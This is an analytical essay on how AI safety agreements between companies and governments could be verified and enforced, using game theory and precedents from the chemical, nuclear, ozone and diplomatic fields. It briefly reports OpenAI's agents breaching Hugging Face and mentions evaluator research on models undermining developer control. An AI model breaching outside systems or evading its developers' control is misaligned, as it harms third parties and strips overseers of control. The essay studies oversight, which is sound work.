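Like the shared computer, these arrangements let evaluators see a lot but publish much less. People are harder to isolate than machines, though. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that METR staff on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

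OpenAI's terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication, under the protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

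Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

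Nightingale's researchers think the limits on Apollo's access may prevent it from reaching a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Evaluators can also get more material than they can analyze themselves. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI after its agents breached Hugging Face. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the researchers said these agents' work was often wrong or missed important details.

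For an AI safety agreement, the biggest gap may be in what OpenAI has asked the four evaluators to examine. Mowshowitz points out that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo is studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, METR is examining one large training run, Transluce is reviewing safety tests, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work could make the models safer, but it would not show whether OpenAI had kept a promise to Anthropic.

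A rival would also want some say in choosing the evaluators, but each company currently chooses its own. METR is a possible starting point because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two companies agreed on a rule and gave METR the same access to check it, METR could tell each whether the other was complying without revealing secrets.

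## Do agreements hold without penalties?

A shared rule is hard to sustain if a company can break it and lose nothing, even when outsiders can check compliance. Hardly any AI agreements set penalties, and no court could collect a fine from the United States or China. A cheater's main risk is usually that the others will stop cooperating too.

### When retaliation is enough

Game theorists have a simple test for whether this fear can prevent cheating. In the earlier example, the two companies each get 3 points per period if both test their models (*R*) and 1 point if neither does (*P*). A company that skips testing while its rival keeps testing gets 5 (*T*). Suppose it does this for *L* periods before the rival responds by skipping tests too, and neither company ever tests again.

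The result depends on how much the company cares about the future. If its future weight *d* is 0.9, a point next period is worth 0.9 points to it now. Over all future periods, honesty is worth *R*/(1 − *d*), while cheating is worth [*T*(1 − *d*ᴸ) + *P* × *d*ᴸ]/(1 − *d*). The company will keep its promise if honesty is worth at least as much, which simplifies to

*d*ᴸ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

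This is Fearon's condition from earlier, counted in periods. With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.50, so a weight of 0.50 is enough if the rival responds after one period. If the rival takes four periods to respond, the company needs a weight of about 0.84.

The weight a company gives the next period depends on both how much it discounts the future and the chance that the agreement will still matter by then. If a period is a month, discounting the future by 10% a year gives a weight above 0.99, which easily meets even the 0.84 threshold. But if there is also a 10% chance each month that one company pulls decisively ahead or a new government scraps the deal, the weight is at most 0.9, and the deal holds only if the rival responds within six months. If that chance is 20% a month, the rival must respond within three months.

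The formula also assumes that the cheater's advantage disappears once the rival responds. In AI the advantage may last, because a company that secretly trained a better model will still have it. The table shows the weight each company needs if the cheater keeps some of its lead.

| Periods before the rival responds | Cheater gets 1 point per period afterwards | Cheater gets 2.5 | Cheater gets 3 |
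|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | No weight below 1 is enough |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.95 | No weight below 1 is enough |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 | No weight below 1 is enough |

In the last column, the cheater does as well after the deal collapses as it would have by complying, so the threat to end the deal doesn't deter cheating. This is the main reason to doubt that retaliation alone could protect a limit on frontier models. The data centre in the earlier example could finish a forbidden training run in about two weeks.

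Adding a penalty can deter cheating when retaliation alone can't. With a weight of 0.8 and a response after four periods, retaliation is too weak even if the cheater keeps no lead, but adding a fine of 4.4 points at the time of the response would be enough to deter cheating. If the cheater keeps a lead worth 3 points per period, the fine has to be 14.4 points, almost three times what the cheater earns from a period of cheating.

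Negotiators can also make cheating less tempting by splitting a large promise into small steps. If cheating on one step brings 3.5 points instead of 5, a weight of 0.67 is enough even when the response takes four periods. For example, the companies could exchange test results one model at a time.

Governments usually retaliate more gradually than the companies in this model. Russia stopped American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023. The United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas, but both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Iran kept complying with the 2015 nuclear deal for a while after the United States withdrew and reimposed sanctions, then gradually reduced its compliance. Limited retaliation kept part of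 each deal in effect for some time, but it did not bring the other side back in either case.

A company that makes a promise alone can't threaten to retaliate, because its rivals have promised nothing. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for its new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

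### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Economists have studied in unusual detail the chemical industry's attempt to regulate itself without penalties. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, required all its members to adopt a programme called Responsible Care.

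The programme's codes list more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress once a year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

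King and Lenox collected emissions reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of product.

Members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. At the firm level, the gap was a statistically significant 0.045 a year, or about a tenth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each firm. That method is better at removing permanent differences between firms, but it relies on the few that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the programme didn't help its members improve faster than that it did harm.

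The programme might have led non-members to cut their emissions faster, an effect this comparison would miss. Emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, and the decline sped up after 1990 mostly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care could have shifted critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

Selection effects are also a problem. The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than others in the same industry. They may have joined because they expected trouble cutting their emissions.

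Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on the fact that a company joins as a whole. If Dow Chemical joins the programme partly because of pressure over a plant in New Jersey, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, for reasons that have nothing to do with Louisiana. The Louisiana plant's later emissions are therefore better evidence of the programme's effect. This method works only if improvements at one plant don't make it easier to clean up the others.

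Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. The exact figure isn't very secure, because an earlier draft with a slightly smaller sample found no reduction on average and an increase of 7–9% in only some versions of the analysis. Neither the draft nor the later paper suggests that the programme reduced pollution.

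Membership could make pollution worse. King and Lenox argue that when every company follows the same code on paper, outsiders find it harder to identify the poor performers, which can then put less effort into cutting pollution.

The programme may have done better on accidents. Some evidence suggests that members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants in the same years, although the size of the difference depends heavily on the method. A plausible explanation is that an explosion is highly visible and expensive for the company that has it, while releasing a few extra tonnes of a toxic chemical mostly harms other people. An agreement without penalties may therefore work better where companies already have their own reasons to be careful.

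### What outside checks added

The American Chemistry Council announced a major reform of Responsible Care in 2002. From 2005, members had to have independent auditors certify them. Researchers have compared members' plants with other chemical plants before and after the change:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions.
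- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

Andrew King, who co-wrote the critical 2000 study, was more positive about the reforms. He says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the association also designed a system for disciplining companies, and that newer research suggested these changes were helping. But that research came out in 2005, the year certification became mandatory, so it can't show much about its effect.

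The audits may have made little difference because they didn't require companies to reach any particular level of emissions. Companies only had to show that they had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, according to a 2013 draft of Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's study. The White House Accord is worryingly similar, since it also asks for audits of internal controls without common technical standards.

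Before 2005, Responsible Care lacked penalties, outside checks and measurable targets. The lack of any of these could explain its poor results, so the program doesn't prove that penalties are necessary. The later studies suggest that adding an auditor isn't enough by itself.

### How nuclear operators police each other

American nuclear operators have had more success. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The operators realised that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, and founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. A panel that President Carter set up had recommended it, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Every American utility with a nuclear plant is now a member.

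INPO sends its own staff and experts from other utilities to inspect each plant. Ho Nieh, who chairs the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said these inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO then gives the plant a numerical grade. James Ellis, who used to run INPO, lists the grades among the reasons it works, along with confidentiality, pressure from the rest of the industry and the involvement of chief executives.

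Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority, according to a presentation at CSIS, a think tank. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can now take the matter to the company's board.

A bad grade also costs a utility money, because INPO's inspections influence the premiums charged by the insurance company that the operators own together (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). The company insures only INPO members, so leaving INPO would be expensive, even though membership is voluntary.

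The NRC, which can close a plant, backs up INPO's pressure on its members. King and Lenox write that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Trout, drawing on Joseph Rees's history *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO leaked damaging information about a plant owner to the NRC to force out two of its top executives. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO can keep its reports confidential and still frighten its members because it can take what it finds to the NRC.

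No American nuclear plant has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. About 100 reactors running for 40 years makes 4,000 reactor-years. A government-commissioned study in 1975 put the risk of serious core damage at 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, so 0.2 accidents would be expected over that period. But the premiums that insurers charged implied a risk of about 1 in 400, or ten accidents, and Trout reports that later accident data fitted the insurers' estimate better. If the insurers were right, something made the plants much safer. It may not have been INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and no group of similar plants stayed outside INPO for comparison.

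INPO also had an easier job than a regulator of AI companies would have. Regulation limited competition between utilities, so a plant that shared its safety methods was unlikely to lose customers to a rival. Better safety also paid for itself, since even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

New companies don't always see it that way. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though some of the others said they might join later. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to cut its own inspections, partly because it thinks the industry's safety culture is strong. Oversight by both INPO and the NRC could therefore weaken at the same time.

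### What AI companies have and lack

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI companies are few, and a disaster at one would hurt them all. In other ways, they're still closer to the chemical companies.

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks** | Mostly the companies themselves | INPO staff and experts from other operators | Evaluators that each company chooses |
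| **Who gets the results** | The trade association | The operator, its board and its insurer | The company, and the public after redactions |
| **Cost of a bad result** | Gentle pressure | Higher premiums, and pressure on executives | Bad publicity, if the evaluator may publish |
| **Regulator behind it** | Pollution laws, but nobody to enforce the codes | The NRC, which can close a plant | State laws and informal federal intervention |
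| **Competition** | Strong | Limited when INPO began | Very strong |

The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious starting point for an AI version of INPO. Thomas notes that it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. It doesn't inspect its members either.

Insurance for large AI accidents is also missing. Trout found that existing policies cover only small and medium ones, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers pulling back. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants governments to require developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a company they own together. This could give each developer a financial reason to watch the others. It would also help with the problem, raised in LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, that certifiers may go easy on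 the companies that pay them.

Insurance has limits, though. Thomas writes that private nuclear insurers together offer only about $500 million of cover per policy, less than the cover for one commercial aircraft. A company that expected to go bankrupt after a disaster wouldn't care much whether the damage came to $1 billion or $1 trillion.

AI companies do face some government pressure. Besides the state laws, the Trump administration regularly stops companies from releasing frontier models, using criteria it hasn't specified, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). But a regulator with secret criteria can't support a shared AI safety code the way the NRC supports INPO's nuclear safety standards, because if developers don't know why the government blocks a model, they can't tell whether following the code would protect them.

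### Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of a treaty that succeeded because it had penalties. It limited CFCs, ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members agreed to stop buying CFCs from countries that stayed out, then to stop selling CFCs to them, and later to stop importing their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

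These restrictions mainly punished countries for staying out, not for cheating after they joined. They gave small countries a strong reason to sign, since most of them imported their CFCs. It's less clear that they explain why the largest producers made such deep cuts, because there are several other explanations:

- **Cheap substitutes.** Chemical companies found replacements faster and more cheaply than they had expected. CFCs were a small part of the business of DuPont, the largest producer, and it could hope to sell the replacements. Some electronics companies saved money by changing how they cleaned circuit boards.
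- **National self-interest.** The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country acted.
- **Money.** China and India joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for developing countries' costs.

The members never had to use the restrictions against a major holdout, so it is difficult to tell whether the threat worked or was unnecessary. Most plausibly, the restrictions and the money brought in countries that had little interest in the ozone layer, while substitutes and self-interest made deep cuts acceptable to the countries that produced most of the CFCs.

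The restrictions on chip exports discussed earlier could play a similar role for AI. But there is no cheap substitute yet for the frontier models that an agreement would limit. A substitute would have to be a safer kind of AI that was about as useful, and if one existed, most companies would switch without much need for threats.

### Help or punishment?

Penalties make the most sense if violators intend to cheat. According to the managerial view described earlier, most don't, because breaches usually come from unclear wording or a lack of capacity. Its main proponents, Chayes and Chayes, also thought sanctions were a poor tool, because they are expensive for the countries that impose them and tend to be used against weaker ones.

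Some of the broken AI promises fit this view well. The White House commitments were ambiguous enough that Wang and colleagues' two scorers often disagreed, so the companies may have read them differently too. Inflection missed the Seoul deadline after losing most of its staff, which a fine wouldn't have fixed.

In an example from a larger country, Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol in 1995 that it couldn't stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline because its economy had collapsed. The members agreed a new timetable with Russia, and foreign donors paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. The other members also restricted Russia's CFC exports in the meantime, so they didn't rely on help alone.

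The evidence from a dispute over a Soviet radar is similarly mixed. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defence didn't allow one. The two governments argued about it for years in their regular meetings, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Nobody imposed a sanction, which fits the managerial view, but the United States had said that it wouldn't complete a new treaty on nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union dealt with the radar.

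Downs and colleagues argue, against the managerial view, that states comply easily because they mostly promise little. The same argument applies to AI. Writing a safety framework takes a company little effort, so failing to write one may well be an oversight, but a company that hides a huge training run knows it is breaking the rules.

Formal penalties can fail against deliberate violations too, especially when the violator has a powerful ally. The organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia blocked stricter measures at the UN Security Council (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). The United States and China also have vetoes there, so if either broke an AI agreement, it could block any punishment by the Council, and the other would have to respond itself.

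A sensible compromise is to begin with questions and help, and to punish only those who still don't comply. INPO does roughly this. But every month of discussion makes *L* longer. If the parties would otherwise respond after one month and they add four months of talks, the monthly weight needed in the earlier example rises from 0.50 to 0.87. The delay hardly matters for a late report. For a suspected training run, the agreement could require the developer to pause the run during the talks, so that it gains nothing from the delay.

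### Can companies legally punish each other?

American AI companies that wanted to add penalties to a shared code would need legal advice on antitrust. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company harmed by one can sue for three times its losses. King and Lenox give antitrust rules as one reason the chemical association had so little power over its members.

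Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too risky. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing to release them is dangerous might have to make a similar argument.

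Procedure also matters. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, even though the exchange had a legal duty to regulate its members. The exchange had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas dealer without telling the dealer why or offering a hearing.

Some ways of responding to a violation are therefore much riskier than others. If several developers jointly persuaded cloud providers to cut off a company that had skipped its safety tests, that would look a lot like a boycott. It is safer for a company to decide by itself to stop sharing its safety research with the violator, or to report the violation to the government. An outside evaluator could also publish what it found. These responses are weaker, but they don't require rivals to agree on how to hurt a competitor.

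Congress could allow stronger penalties. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, proposes copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American securities firms. Every firm has to join. FINRA can fine its members or ban them from the business, and they can appeal to a government agency and then to the courts. The agency also has to approve FINRA's rules. Because the law sets out this arrangement, rival firms can accept common standards through FINRA without breaking antitrust law.

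Thomas thinks that an AI version of FINRA might have about a dozen members, which would make them easier to supervise. But each member would also have more power, and they could be tempted to write rules that suited themselves or to go easy on each other. FINRA's record is mixed, since it failed to catch Bernie Madoff's fraud.

A law like this would also apply only in the United States, so it could penalize OpenAI or Google for breaking a rule but not a Chinese developer. If American companies had to slow down while Chinese ones didn't, they would soon ask Congress to lift the requirement.

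## Do mediators and outside guarantors help?

No court has authority over the United States and China, but other countries could help them agree. A mediator helps rivals reach a deal but isn't bound by it. A guarantor promises to act if one of them breaks it. Most of the evidence on both comes from wars and military crises. In those settings, mediators seem to make a deal more likely, but the deal can be less stable a few years later. Guarantors have a better record of making deals last, though the evidence comes from few cases.

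### What a mediator can and can't find out

Wilkenfeld, Young and colleagues (2006), in *Mediating International Crises*, distinguish three approaches to mediation. A mediator can help the parties communicate (facilitation), propose terms (formulation), or use rewards and sanctions to push them towards a deal (manipulation). In the failed talks between OpenAI and Anthropic on testing each other's models, a mediator could have relayed offers or drafted a clause on what happens to the data. A government could also have threatened new rules unless the companies reached a deal.

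A mediator can relay offers, but each side has a reason to hide the least it would accept. In the earlier example of two companies, shared testing was worth 6 points in total and neither would accept less than 1. Suppose each company tells a mediator its minimum in confidence, and the mediator gives each its stated minimum plus half of what is left. If both are honest, each gets 3. If company A claims to need 3 and company B is honest, A gets 4 and B gets 2. B has the same reason to exaggerate, and if both claim to need 4, the mediator will wrongly conclude that no deal is possible.

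Kydd (2002) argues in *Which Side Are You On?*, a paper about war, that a party that would bluff to its enemy will also bluff to a mediator who passes messages on. So a mediator needs its own sources of information, such as spies or long experience of the other side. It also needs the parties to believe what it tells them.

### Why bias can make a mediator more believable

Kydd's 2003 model suggests that a neutral mediator may not be credible, although many diplomats think mediators should be neutral.

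Suppose A and B are in a dispute over 100 points. A can demand 50, which B will certainly accept, or 70, which B might accept or fight. A fight leaves A with 30. A thinks there is a 60% chance that B would accept the larger demand, which makes it worth 54 points on average. A therefore demands 70, and about 40 of every 100 such disputes end in a fight.

If a mediator judged B correctly 80% of the time and A trusted the mediator, A would demand 70 only when told that B would give in. Only 8 disputes in 100 would then end in a fight, because the mediator would misjudge 8 of the 40 opponents who were ready to fight.

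But a neutral mediator that only wants peace has no reason to be honest. If it thinks B would give in and says so, A makes the large demand, which carries a 1 in 7 chance of a fight. If it says B would fight, A makes the modest demand and there is no fight, so the mediator will always say B would fight. A can work this out and will ignore the mediator, so the 40 fights happen anyway.

A mediator that wants A to do well has a reason to tell the truth. When the mediator thinks B would give in, telling A so raises A's average result from 50 points to about 64. If the mediator would lose 20 points in a fight, the 1 in 7 risk of one lowers its own average result by about 3. It will therefore be honest as long as it cares about A's points at least a fifth as much as A does. A can then also believe the mediator when it advises restraint.

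A mediator can also be too biased. A fanatical ally would encourage the side it advises to make the large demand even against an opponent who would probably fight. The acceptable range of bias can be narrow. In Kydd's numerical illustration, where war harms the mediator as much as the side it advises, the mediator has to care roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much about the outcome as that side does.

Even a believable mediator can do harm. The table shows what happens in the example if A starts out more pessimistic.

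| Fights per 100 disputes | A thinks B will probably give in (60%) | A thinks B will probably fight (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator, or one that A ignores | 40 | 0 |
| A mediator that A believes | 8 | 12 |

In the right-hand column, A would have made the modest demand without advice, and the mediator sometimes encourages it to ask for more. Kydd expects this case to be rare, because disputes in which one side is already willing to concede a lot tend to end before a mediator arrives.

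In the model, B accepts even a mediator who favours A, because refusing would look like an attempt to hide weakness. If B really is ready to fight, it also wants A to hear this from someone A trusts.

Kydd illustrates the argument with two cases. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. He was right, but he was known to sympathise with Britain, and they didn't believe him. In 1999 a Russian envoy persuaded Slobodan Milosevic to accept a deal over Kosovo by warning that NATO was preparing to invade. Russia was on Serbia's side, so its warning was believable. But NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months, which may have done more to persuade Milosevic than the warning did.

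Some broader evidence supports the model. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's study of crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that a challenger did worse when the mediator was its ally. This fits the model, but an ally can also threaten to withdraw its help, so the challenger may have yielded out of fear rather than because it believed the mediator. Carnevale and Choi's *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes* describes laboratory research in which a mediator closer to one side could be effective, especially if it behaved even-handedly.

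Kydd's result also depends on what the parties are unsure about. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, Kydd finds that when the parties doubt that a rival will keep its word, mediators who favour one side or only want cooperation are ineffective. The best mediator in this case cares about the issue but holds a moderate position. A desire to protect a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias or indifference. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, add that democracies may be more believable mediators because their press is more likely to expose a lie.

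### Why mediated deals can wear off

*Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared the three styles of mediation in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Manipulation did the most to help the parties reach a formal agreement and to end the crisis, but facilitation did the most to keep tension lower afterwards.

Beardsley (2008), in *Agreement without Peace?*, studied the same period and found a similar trade-off between reaching an agreement and keeping it. As Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarise the results, mediation made formal agreements more likely and lowered the risk of renewed conflict for the first few years. But in the long run, peace was more likely to break down after mediated crises than after unmediated ones.

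Beardsley attributes this to the artificial incentives that mediators create. Suppose a limit on AI would be worth 100 points a year to two countries together, but one expects to get 60 without it and the other 50. No split of 100 satisfies both. If a mediator adds 20 points a year in trade concessions, a deal becomes possible. But if the mediator loses interest after three years and ends the concessions, the deal is worth 10 points a year less than the two countries expect to get without it, and at least one of them will want to leave. The same thing can happen if the mediator keeps providing the concessions but one country's prospects outside the deal improve.

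Leaders may also want a mediator for reasons that have little to do with peace. Beardsley (2010), in *Pain, pressure and political cover*, argues that a mediator can take some of the blame for unpopular concessions. That helps a leader sign, but it doesn't make the next leader any more likely to support the concessions. Other leaders accept mediation only to gain time. In an AI race, a country that was catching up could benefit a lot from a year of talks.

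*Politics by Means Other than War*, a dissertation by Beardsley (2006), shows that mediation can look less or more effective than it is, depending on which cases mediators get. Mediated deals may break down because mediators get the hardest cases. A series of mediators failed in the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo from 1998 to 2002, but seven states and several rebel groups were fighting, and almost anyone would have struggled. President Carter, on the other hand, got much of the credit for the 1978 peace deal between Egypt and Israel, but peace was already likelier than usual when he stepped in, because the Egyptian president had risked his standing at home and among his allies by visiting Jerusalem the year before.

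Beardsley addressed this by modeling the outcome together with which disputes get a mediator, and what kind. Mediators were more common when a dispute was manageable or when somebody had a devious reason to want talks. After this correction, mediation still helped resolve disputes, and some factors that had seemed irrelevant, such as the type of mediator and the balance of power, turned out to matter.

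Experiments avoid the problem more directly because researchers decide which negotiations have a mediator. In an earlier paper, *Mediating International Crises*, Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues (2003) found that mediation in simulated crises led to more agreements, faster endings and happier participants. But a simulation ends within hours, so it can't show whether a deal would survive for ten years.

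The long-term result is therefore less certain than the short-term one. The difficulty of mediated conflicts doesn't explain it well on its own, because harder conflicts should make peace riskier from the start, yet mediated peace looks safer for the first few years. Another possible explanation is that mediators tend to arrive when both sides are exhausted, and fighting resumes once the two sides recover. Pospieszna and Schneider also cite a 1999 study by Suzanne Werner that found no effect of mediation on how long peace lasts after a war.

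Research on outside pressure is consistent with Beardsley's findings. Pechenkina's *Third-Party Pressure for Peace* (2020) matched similar ceasefires with and without pressure, using cases that began between 1914 and 2001. Ceasefires under diplomatic pressure were more likely to break down, economic pressure made no difference in the long run, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. Pressure that takes little commitment from outsiders may get both sides to sign without changing what either wants.

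One response is for the mediator to stay after the signing. HD Centre's *It ain’t over ’til it’s over* reports that many critics complain that mediators leave once they have a deal, and it examines whether they could also help afterward.

### What makes a ceasefire last

The terms of a ceasefire also matter. In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) examined how long peace lasted after wars by estimating the risk, at each point, that a peace that had held so far would break down. Fortna controlled for factors including how decisively one side had won, how costly the war had been and how strong each side was. These controls are important because critics argue that agreements merely reflect how likely the war was to resume anyway.

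Peace lasted longer under stronger agreements, and demilitarised zones, explicit third-party guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all helped. Fortna (2004), in *Interstate Peacekeeping*, also found that peace between states lasts longer when outsiders monitor it. Selection probably doesn't explain these results, because states usually put more effort into a ceasefire when peace is harder to keep.

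Strong terms may not be enough to make an agreement last. Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, accept that strong terms help but challenge the idea that they decide whether an agreement lasts.

The most striking evidence for guarantors comes from civil wars. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. The two sides negotiated in 17 of them. Outside powers guaranteed the settlement in six of those cases, and all six succeeded, compared with two of the other 11. Mediation was almost unrelated to success in the 17 cases. Walter argues that mediators often get credit for guarantees that their home countries provide.

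The reason is that civil wars end with at least one army disbanding. Two countries can sign a peace treaty and keep their forces, but rebels who hand in their weapons can't defend themselves if the government breaks its promise. Walter thinks a guarantor can reassure them if it meets three conditions:

- It has its own reasons to uphold the deal.
- It is strong enough to punish either side, and willing to do it.
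- It can demonstrate this in advance, for example by stationing troops.

If guarantees made no difference, the chance that all six guaranteed settlements would be among the eight successes would be about 1 in 440. But the perfect record partly reflects how Walter classified the cases. A very large foreign force counted as a guarantee only if it brought peace, which affects the two Lebanese settlements. Without them, the chance is about 1 in 90. In Chad, three other African countries were supposed to provide a peacekeeping force, but it didn't arrive on time and the settlement collapsed. Walter counts this as a case without a guarantee, but a drafter deciding whether to rely on an outsider's promise should probably count it as a guarantee that failed, which makes the record six out of seven.

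Guarantors may also choose wars that are already about to end. Walter read the history of each case to check this and found that security was usually the last and hardest issue to settle, often after the parties had agreed on politics and economics. That makes it less likely that the guarantees had no effect.

Later research mostly supports using outside forces. *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reviewed many studies and found a very strong link between peacekeepers and peace. But outsiders have their own interests. *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* (Ogutcu-Fu, 2020) argues that countries that intervened in a civil war continue to influence their wartime ally after the peace agreement, so a former backer isn't automatically a good guarantor.

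### Who could mediate an AI agreement?

All of this carries over to AI only by analogy, but it helps to identify what each possible mediator lacks.

The White House has plenty of leverage over American companies, since it can block their models and buy their products. It brought rivals together to sign the 2026 Accord. It isn't independent, though, because it wants those companies to beat China's, and it let Meta's chief executive draft the text. By Kydd's argument, some bias needn't stop it from being useful. The larger risk, which Beardsley describes, is that the companies signed to please a president and will lose interest when he does. After the 2024 election, few signatories of Biden's commitments would say clearly that they would keep them. The White House also can't mediate talks with China, because it is one of the parties.

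Britain has experience as a host, and its planned Manchester Compact would let it propose terms, but it has few rewards or threats to use with either superpower. As an American ally, it might convince Washington that China would walk away from a demand, if it knew enough about China to judge. Beijing would be much less likely to believe it, which was Haig's problem in Argentina. Pakistan is closer to China, but it probably knows less about what Washington would accept. Kydd thinks good mediators are rare because the better a country knows one side, the more likely it is to share that side's views.

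American and Chinese scientists have also met unofficially. In March 2024 a group including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and proposed "red lines" for AI, such as a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. These scientists have no leverage and can't commit their governments to anything. They are also unlikely to know how much Trump or Xi would concede.

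Neutral experts could still help when both sides are unsure about the same facts, rather than about each other's intentions. Kydd suggests that a neutral expert can be believable in that case. Neither government knows for certain which capabilities are dangerous or whether a proposed inspection would work, and both would gain from a good answer. The experts would have to be careful not to exaggerate the danger to get a deal, because then the governments would not believe them, just as they would not believe a neutral mediator.

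A company may be less open with an inspector who is also trying to negotiate with it. This is a drawback of using an evaluator such as METR as a go-between, though companies might want to because METR already works with several of them.

### Who could guarantee one?

A guarantor for a US-China agreement would be even harder to find, because no country is strong enough to punish both. Taiwan and the Netherlands come closest, since their companies make most of the advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence, so the United States would have little reason to fear a Taiwanese threat to cut off its chip supply.

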